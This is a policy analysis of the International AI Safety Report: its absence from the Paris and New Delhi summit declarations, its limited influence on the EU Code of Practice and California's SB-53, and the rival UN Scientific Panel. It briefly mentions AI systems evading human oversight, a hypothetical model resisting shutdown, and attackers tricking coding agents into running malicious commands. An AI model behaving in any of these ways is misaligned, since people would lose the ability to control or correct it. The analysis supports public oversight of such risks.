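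Another worry is that other governments might follow the United States out. None did in February 2026, not even close American allies such as Japan, South Korea and Israel. But if the United States decided late, they may have had little time to react, or may not have known. The next edition will be a better test, because every government will know that the United States has left once when it decides whether to appear in it.

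## What did the Paris and New Delhi summits do with the report?

Most of the governments that back the International AI Safety Report have signed summit texts that leave it out. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers promised to advance future reports of its kind. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 does not mention the Report, and neither does the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which does not contain the word "safety". Bengio presented the Report in both cities, but it had little visible effect on what governments signed there.

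### What governments had promised

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments called for a shared understanding of the risks. They also acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said it was especially urgent to understand such dangers better.

The promises in Seoul were more specific. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to use assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies where appropriate. That short title did not appear on a cover until eight months later.

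A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They noted the Interim Report, resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports on AI risk, and looked forward to the full edition before the Paris summit. They also planned to define the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready by the summit. Their examples were help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight, both of which the Report covers at length.

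China did not join the ministers' statement, but all four hosts of the summits from 2025 to 2028 did. By joining, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates associated themselves with the Report.

### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and coordinated governance. The practical measures were a platform for "public interest" AI with nine founding countries, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI and work.

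The fifth of the statement's six numbered paragraphs covers safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised only to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control do not appear, nor do the thresholds ministers had hoped to propose by then.

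The 2025 Report was already out, but the scientific body the signatories named was the UN Scientific Panel, which did not exist until August. The signatories also wanted to avoid duplication between international efforts.

The Report was already missing from the Paris statement before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent delegations a nearly final draft on 7 February, and its paragraph on safety was the same as in the version adopted four days later. Whoever left the Report out did not do so because of last-minute arguments in Paris.

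### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China. The American and British governments refused for very different reasons, and their refusals got most of the attention.

According to CSIS, the Trump administration reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that hasty regulation could kill the technology. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that American officials had demanded that the final statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement refers to the environment and the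 UN but not to existential risk.

A British spokesperson said the summit text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The second complaint is close to the Report's subject, but none of Britain's reported objections concerned the Report itself, which is odd because Britain had commissioned and paid for it.

Four other countries that attended Bletchley are missing from the list of signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. According to RUSI's commentary, several such countries refused to sign.

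### Where the Report appeared in Paris

When the 2025 Report came out, France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, said in the UK government's press release that its insights would inform crucial discussions in Paris. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose officials helped to prepare the summit, lists the Report among the subjects of the summit's "Trust in AI" track. That track also covered the network of AI safety institutes and the companies' safety commitments from Seoul. The other four tracks dealt with work, public interest AI, innovation and culture, and global governance.

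The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* credits Bletchley with starting an effort to build "a solid scientific consensus", without naming the Report. It then says it is time for technical solutions and common standards. France, the host, seems to have thought that others had already completed the scientific stage. That was premature, since it is hard to write standards for risks nobody can measure, and the experts behind the 2025 Report still disagreed about most of the future risks.

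The UK government's page for the 2025 Report states that it "was presented at" the Paris summit. This is probably true, but it makes the Report sound more prominent there than it was. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote RUSI's commentary, recalled that discussion of the Report was held in a back room. Participating organizations had to move presentations on security threats and the companies' safety frameworks to hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city. A second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, reports that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

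CSIS noted that Bengio was very active at the side events. The schedule for one of them, Renaissance Numérique's *AI evaluation and learning from high stakes industries and technologies*, gave him ten minutes to present the Report, followed by an hour-long panel discussion.

Some participants thought the Report didn't suit the occasion. ITU's *AI Action Summit report*, a document in the library of the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit focused on "tools not rules". It also reports that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The complaint about length is fair, but the contrast between tools and rules is less fair because the Report describes many tools and proposes no rules.

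### The New Delhi Declaration

India's AI Impact Summit, a year later, was far bigger. It ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, and its exhibition stayed open a day longer. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that 300,000 people were admitted. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements of the declaration at the summit's end. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development.

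The Declaration has seven pillars, which India called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Most come with a new platform, charter or handbook, such as the Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries copy successful uses of AI from each other. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not mention the Report or any of the three earlier summits, and it does not contain the word "risk".

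The New Delhi text comes closest to discussing risk in its pillar on secure and trusted AI. At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The new sentence is so similar that it was probably written with the Bletchley one at hand, but it refers to security aspects instead of risks and calls understanding them still important rather than urgent. The remedies that follow are also different: voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies "that enable innovation".

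This pillar's one practical product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Countries without their own testing institute might find it useful. But governments also need to know what test results mean and how far to trust them, which the Report is meant to explain.

| Text | Signatories | Mention of the Report | Wording on safety or security | What it mainly promotes |
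|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29, including the EU | None; Britain announced the Report a day later | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Understanding and managing the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 11, including the EU | Named as a guide for policy | Safety is "a key element" of responsible innovation | Cooperation on safety science |
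| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 28, including the EU | Interim Report named, with a promise to advance future reports | Severe risks from weapons and from systems that evade oversight | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | None | AI's benefits depend on "Trust and Safety" | Access, innovation, jobs and sustainability |
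| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92, including the EU | None | "Potential security aspects" | Access, adoption, skills and growth |

### The Report in New Delhi

Bengio's team published the 2026 Report 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened. Brookings confirms that Bengio presented it there but gives no details of the session. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had stressed safety in his foreword to the Report, but the Declaration that his government then guided to adoption has one paragraph on security and none on safety. Unlike the foreword, the Declaration needed the agreement of dozens of governments, including one that had just taken its name off the Report.

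Leading AI companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test the systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, pointed out that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. The commitments might still give the Report's writers better evidence on jobs and on how well models work across cultures.

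People at the summit talked a lot about danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both Brakel and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was less critical. Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

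### Why Washington signed this time

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Its name appeared on the list a day after Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation and directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as clearly positive, though perhaps only cosmetic. He complained of an "atmosphere of fear" in international forums and argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

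The Declaration contains little that American officials had objected to in Paris, so the American signature is less of a contradiction than it looks. The text creates no authority over anyone, respects "national sovereignty" and leaves out the UN, diversity and climate change. Brookings suggests that the signature might be a sign of some openness to voluntary cooperation.

That explanation is incomplete, because the same government had declined to back the 2026 Report less than three weeks earlier, and backing it would not have bound anybody either. It probably mattered more that the Report is largely about risks, while the Declaration is about adoption, which Kratsios had come to promote. His speech announced a scheme to include foreign companies in packages of American AI exports, new programmes to help poorer countries finance their purchases, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help install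 the technology.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. It had objected that the Paris text was not clear enough on governance and had too little on national security, and the New Delhi text is no better on either. Either the British government had lowered its expectations, or it had not given all its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

### Did the summits abandon their scientific basis?

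According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bletchley had three aims: to strengthen the science of frontier risk through the Report, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on dangers that cross borders. He wrote that discussion of risk in Paris was "not so much deprioritised as excised". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Much of the attention went to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for India within two years.

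The other reading is that the Bletchley summit was too small and reflected the worries of rich countries. It was limited to about 100 people from 30 countries. According to France's press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the Declaration in New Delhi, 64 had not taken part at Bletchley, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Fiji. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A government with almost none of it may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of systems it does not have. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the New Delhi summit's motto of welfare and happiness for all, and said that no credible summit in the West would have had one like it.

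The wider agenda explains why safety was less central in Paris and New Delhi, but not why the summit statements left out the Report. The ministers' statement in Seoul covered safety, innovation and inclusivity and still named the Report, and Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. One more sentence in the Paris or New Delhi statement would have taken nothing away from access or skills. Poorer countries arguably need a free review of the evidence more than Britain does, since most of them have no institute to test models.

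The wider agenda also did not always serve the people it was meant for. Perrigo found little mention in New Delhi of the risk that AI coding tools might displace India's technology workers, although the Report has a section on risks of this kind.

Nearly all of the Report's backers continued to support its publication, so it is too strong to say that the governments abandoned it. But they stopped using it as a basis for their joint agreements. The Report was meant to inform policy, and a summit where ministers negotiate a joint text is one of the few places where all of them could have used it together.

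How much was lost depends on what a summit can achieve. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so the rest of the world has hardly any leverage over them. If he is right, a better paragraph in the Declaration would have changed little. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself argued after Paris that steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake. He expected the attempt to produce a confused mixture of issues and weak results on all of them, and preferred separate talks on security risks among the countries with the most advanced AI. Some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

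### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported from New Delhi. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of its two priorities is AI as a driver of prosperity for all. The other, "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", brings back a mention of safety.

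Neither this page nor the Swiss Federal Council's press release, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), mentions the Report. Both date from August 2026, ten months before the summit, and the Swiss describe their plans as open to new developments. Anyone who wants the Report on the agenda can still propose it, since the preparations include consultations with governments, researchers and civil society.

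There are some reasons to expect the report to be better received in Geneva than in New Delhi. The Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for ten years, and should know how scientists from rival countries can work on a common result. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promised in *From New Delhi to Geneva* to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, including Bletchley. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland wanted to connect rule-making, science and practical uses more closely. He also wanted developing countries to take part, so the Swiss seem to consider the two aims compatible.

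All three long editions came out within three weeks of a summit, and the last two summits were in February. If Bengio's team waits for the Geneva summit in June, the gap between full editions will grow from about 12 months to 16. If it publishes in February again, the report's evidence will be at least half a year old when delegates meet.

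## Has the report changed laws, policies or company practice?

Regulators, parliaments and companies have been writing rules for AI, often about the same risks that the International AI Safety Report covers. The clearest evidence that the Report influenced these rules is in a draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The drafters used the Interim Report to help choose which risks the Code would cover, but they removed the reference to it before they finished the Code.

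### Four grades of influence

A document can influence policy to different degrees. The weakest is citation, where somebody mentions, summarizes or shares the Report. Borrowing is stronger, where the people writing a law, a standard or a company's safety rules take a definition, category or finding from the Report. A stated reason is stronger still, where an official publicly gives the Report as a reason for a decision. The strongest is a changed decision, which a government or company would not have made without the Report.

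Suppose a government wants to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. If the notes to the bill mention the Report's chapter on biological weapons, that is a citation. If the bill itself uses the Report's description of the danger, that is borrowing. If the minister tells parliament that the chapter persuaded her, that is a stated reason. The bill is a changed decision only if she would not have proposed it without the Report. That is hard to establish, because ministers also quote scientists to support decisions they have already made.

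The best evidence that the Report changed a decision would be a record showing that officials planned one thing, read the Report and then did another. Governments often keep such records confidential for years, so the Report may have had more influence than is visible in public documents.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to help show that they comply with the Act. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter say they are independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed nine months earlier.

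The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* dates to 19 December 2024, refers to the Interim Report. It explains how the drafters selected the systemic risks that every signatory would have to consider. One test was whether a risk was "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance", and the draft gives four examples of such guidance: the Interim Report, a G7 code of conduct, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future risks.

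This counts as borrowing, because the drafters used the Interim Report for a specific purpose in a text meant to guide regulation. But they borrowed little, since the test was one of ten considerations and the Interim Report was one of four examples. The same risks would probably have passed without it.

The drafters also had a source with more authority, the AI Act, whose recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and problems of human control over AI. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report came out, so the Report cannot be the reason the law mentions these dangers. The drafters would almost certainly have included them in the Code without the Report.

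The final version of the safety chapter in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July, does not name the Report. It says only that the list of risks takes "international approaches" into account. The drafters dropped the test that mentioned the Interim Report but kept those based on the Act and on the nature of each risk, such as how fast it could spread.

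There is no sign that the chairs had lost confidence in the Report. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, they wrote that they had mainly simplified and clarified the text. The EU's AI Office had also suggested in the second draft that some of the considerations might belong in its own guidelines instead.

| Risk in the second draft | Treatment in the final Code | Class in the 2025 Report |
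|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Kept | Malicious use |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Kept | Malicious use (chemical and biological only) |
| Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Kept as "harmful manipulation" | Malicious use |
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Moved to a longer list of examples | Malfunction (as bias) |
| Loss of human oversight | Kept as "loss of control" | Malfunction |

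The Report's three classes of risk did not influence this list. All four remaining risks are "systemic" under the AI Act, but the 2025 Report put none of them in its systemic class, which it reserved for the effects of widespread use. The drafters had to follow the Act's terminology, so they could not have adopted the Report's classes.

The final Code also defines loss of control differently from the 2025 Report. Under the Code, it means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 Report's definition was narrower because it also required that there be no clear way to regain control. If a model resisted a shutdown command for a day before engineers stopped it, that might count under the Code but not under the 2025 Report. The Code's definition is more useful to regulators, who want companies to act well before a loss of control becomes permanent.

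Other similarities have a different origin. Companies that sign the Code recognize the importance of the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. The principle comes from the EU's treaties, which are much older than the Report, though it sounds like an answer to the evidence dilemma.

Samwald and colleagues name outside research where it is useful to them, including a study by RAND, an American research organization, on protecting model weights from theft. They suggest that companies explain how far their security follows guidance of this kind. A company can compare its own protections with the specific ones RAND recommends, but it has less to follow in the International AI Safety Report, which describes safeguards without recommending any.

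The Report could still become part of the Code's process. When companies that have signed the Code list possible risks, they must consider information from the AI Office, the EU's panel of scientific experts, and any other initiative the office endorses for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the international network of AI safety institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the office endorsed the Report, the companies would have to consider each new edition. This would be easy for the EU because Juha Heikkilä, its nominee to the Report's panel, advises the AI Office.

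### California's expert report and SB-53

California's main law on frontier AI, SB-53, is more closely connected to expert advice. On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed a stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had asked three experts for help with AI policy. *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) names them as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

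Newsom asked for advice four months before the 2025 Report came out, so that edition cannot have prompted his request. The Interim Report was already available, but the political fight over the vetoed bill is enough to explain why he asked.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. According to an unofficial website that hosts the report, its recommendations informed the final provisions of SB-53, including the structure of CalCompute, a public computing consortium. If this is right, the Californian report came close to changing a decision. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, about three months after the report came out.

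It is much harder to identify what the International AI Safety Report contributed. Its most visible connection to California's report is the two lead writers of the California report. Rishi Bommasani was already one of the writers of the 2025 Report when he worked on California's. The Carnegie Endowment lists Scott Singer as an author of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, which appeared eight months after California's report. His work on that edition came too late to influence California's report, though his experience in California may have influenced the 2026 edition.

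Bommasani could have brought definitions or findings from one project to the other, which would count as borrowing. The timing and the people involved don't support a grade higher than borrowing.

### Research priorities

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a clearer case of borrowing, because it explicitly builds on the 2025 Report. It came out of a scientific conference in Singapore in spring 2025 and sorts research into three areas: making AI systems trustworthy, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

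This fits the original commission, which included identifying research priorities. The ban on policy recommendations also affects this kind of use least, since scientists can respond to a gap in the evidence without a new law. But the Consensus does not oblige any government or company to fund the work it lists. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Senior Adviser to the Report, also co-wrote the Consensus.

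### Letters, web pages and parliaments

Governments have often shared the Report without announcing a decision alongside it. On the day the 2025 Report came out, Kyle sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and promised to place another in the library of each House of Parliament. He described it as an evidence base and a future resource for policymakers. His letter opens with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth and contains no new measures in response to the risks.

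The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues repeats the Report's three classes of risk, with an example of each. This is only a citation, because the government summarized the Report without using the classes in a policy of its own. The page announces no decision, though a summary can help officials who will never read 220 pages.

*What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, from the British technology trade association techUK, lists the Report's publication as one of the summit's four key developments. It counts publication itself as an achievement, so it provides little evidence of whether anyone acted on the Report.

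The gaps that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November 2026 resemble those in the Second Key Update. The committee may have learned about them from the Report, but it could also have learned about them from witnesses, the companies or the research that Bengio's team had reviewed. The resemblance therefore does not prove that the Report influenced the committee, or even that the committee cited it.

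### Company safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks cover many of the Report's subjects, but companies did not get the idea for them from the Report. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before Britain had commissioned the Report. Other companies promised frameworks of their own at the Seoul summit, four days after the Interim Report came out, which was too soon for it to have persuaded many of them.

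Companies that write or revise a framework now have more practical sources to draw on. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code, and to a lesser extent on SB-53 and a review of the elements common to existing company policies. Developers can learn from these documents what they need to know about what regulators will ask for and what competitors already do.

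The Report might therefore influence companies indirectly. If it helped the EU's drafters choose a risk to include in the Code, a company that wrote a framework to comply with the Code would be responding to the Report without citing it. But the Report contributed little to the Code, so it probably contributed even less to any framework based on the Code.

Companies have also influenced the Report through their own tests and their comments on drafts. If a company's framework and the Report use the same terms, the terms may have come from the company.

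Three companies took precautions against biological weapons in 2025 in response to their own tests, not the report.

### The same experts on both sides

Shared authorship makes nearly all of this evidence harder to interpret. At least five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs listed in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had also worked on the Report:

| Person | Role in the EU's Code | Role in the International AI Safety Report |
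|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical measures against risk | Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical measures against risk | Lead writer of the 2025 Report |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, companies' governance of risk | Senior Adviser to the 2025 Report |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Expert Advisory Panel |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Writer of the 2025 Report |

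By the final version, Bommasani's part was transparency, according to *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website where another vice-chair, Zacherl (2025), provides the full text. Bommasani and Anka Reuel, also a vice-chair, worked on California's report too. A fairly small group of people who knew each other's work wrote much of what was published on frontier AI policy in 2025.

Bengio, Privitera and Schaake were among the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups who together presented the part of the second draft that refers to the Interim Report. The experts were therefore partly citing their own earlier work, which makes the reference weaker evidence of the report's influence. The same is true of the Singapore Consensus.

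A rule may resemble the Report because the Report influenced the rule, because the rule influenced the Report, or because the same experts brought the same views to both. For example, Samwald and colleagues had removed discrimination from the Code's main list of risks by July 2025, and the 2026 Report dropped its chapter on bias seven months later. Bengio and Privitera were planning the 2026 Report while they were finishing the Code, so the two decisions may be connected, but nobody outside the projects can tell which was made first.

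The Report may still have influenced the Code through the people who worked on both. Spending a year reviewing evidence with dozens of other specialists could well have changed how Bengio or Privitera thought about a rule, and they could have used what they learned without citing the Report. Working on the Report might have trained some of the people who write AI policy. This sort of influence could matter more than citations, but it leaves very little evidence.

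Consultation also limited what the experts could write. The chairs received 427 submissions in the first consultation on the Code, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They also held workshops with the companies and met representatives of the EU's member states and the European Parliament. The four risks remained in the final list despite objections from many people unconnected to the Report.

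However, the Commission would probably have wanted Bengio to lead a working group even if the Report had never existed. He was already one of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the AI Office selected the chairs for their expertise, experience and independence. Much of his advice would have reached the Code without the Report.

More convincing evidence would come from people with no role in the project. If a regulator in a country without a panel member defined a risk in the Report's words and cited it, shared authorship could not explain the choice. The borrowing in the EU and in Singapore doesn't meet this standard. No case here shows an official giving the Report as a reason for a decision, or shows that a decision would have gone the other way without it.

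### Can a report without recommendations be blamed for inaction?

Bengio thinks governments now have to act. When the 2026 Report came out, he told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than methods of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". As an example, he said that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. He hoped the New Delhi summit would help countries coordinate informally, but did not expect it to produce a treaty.

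Yoshua Bengio's team hoped the 2026 Report would start serious conversations among policymakers. That is a modest aim, and it is hard to hold the team responsible for what happens after those conversations. Governments asked for a report without recommendations, so they cannot reasonably criticise it for making none.

California's experience suggests that a report's influence depends heavily on the instructions its experts receive. Newsom's experts included some members of Bengio's team, but this time they could make recommendations, and they advised one government that was already considering a law. Bengio's team wrote for 30 governments with very different laws and interests. Recommendations might have led to more action in a few countries but caused several others to leave the panel.

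The rule does not excuse every weakness, however, because Bengio's team decides which risks to cover. In the same interview, he worried that people were paying too little attention to how companies might use AI to build monopolies and how politicians might use it to keep power. The 2026 Report had just dropped its chapter on market concentration, so a government that relied on it would find little about the monopoly risk.

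The writers could also make the Report more useful without recommending anything, for instance by estimating how many models a given legal threshold would cover, or by comparing what regulators learn from mandatory reporting with what companies disclose voluntarily. There is still little evidence for such comparisons because most of the rules are new, but a legislator choosing between two drafts of a bill needs this kind of analysis more than another test score.

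The 2025 Report came out between the second and third drafts of the EU's Code, more than five months before the final version, and the Report's Chair was helping to write the Code, so timing was not the main obstacle to using it. The drafters evidently did not need to cite a review of the evidence to justify covering risks that were already in the law.

Governments are mainly responsible for using the Report, and some of them had said in Seoul that they intended to let such assessments guide their policies. They didn't set a deadline or agree to publish how they had used the assessments. If each government published a short response to every edition, stating which findings it accepted and what it planned to do about them, the public could check whether it was acting on that intention, and the scientists wouldn't have to recommend any policies.

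## Is the United Nations scientific panel a partner or a replacement?

The UN Scientific Panel has so far behaved more like a possible successor to the International AI Safety Report than a partner. It covers nearly all of the Report's subjects and most of those that the 2026 Report dropped. In September 2026 it published an assessment of the break-in at Hugging Face, while the Report's team seems to have published nothing about it. But the panel says much less than the Report about some of the most serious risks, and no government appears to have proposed replacing the Report with it.

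### How the panel came about

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed the panel in 2024, and governments agreed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set out the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must write an annual report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and can add short thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Like the Report's writers, its members may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their work excludes AI for military purposes.

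The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The panel is guaranteed a chance to present its annual report there. The Report's team has never had such a guarantee and depends on each summit's host to include it.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in autumn 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The 19 women and 21 men on the panel come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members come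 from African countries. Russia and Iran, which have no seat on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, have one member each.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Like Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran is involved in both projects, as a member of the UN panel and India's nominee to the Report's panel.

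### Objections from governments

The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt the resolution on the panel without a vote in August 2025. It did object to another resolution at the same meeting, demanding a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and casting the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

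Less than six months later, when the Assembly appointed the members, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body has any power to regulate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also reports that Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, raised a possible conflict of interest.

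WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, along with Russia and China. But these countries wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to make a core issue of capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment. Britain asked the members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules.

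The American government has taken some part in the process. Brookings notes that a White House adviser spoke at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, stressing adoption and economic growth. But the government has refused to back the Report and voted against the UN panel's members, so it is unlikely to treat either as its main source of evidence.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

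The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The members had less than four months to write it, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It is 58 pages long, including references. Its central warning, that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities, is close to the main conclusion of the 2026 Report.

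| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its future course | The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable gains, if local services and trained people are in place |
| Economy | Employment of young American workers in exposed jobs fell by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect |
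| Security, systems and environment | Attackers could trick popular coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI systems persuade people as well as true ones do |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages |
| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

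The UN panel differs from the Report most in its attention to benefits. The Report focuses on identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them, according to a press release carried by AAP, while the panel also examines when AI helps. In India, for instance, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness, but only because clinics could already provide follow-up treatment.

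Covering both benefits and harms is useful because the same tool can cause both. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results on mathematics practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints and guided students through the steps improved them by 127%. On a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, which suggests they had learned less than their practice results implied. The guided version reduced this problem.

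The panel also gives more space to countries that use AI without developing it. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel argues that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. AI can also make dangerous mistakes in neglected languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

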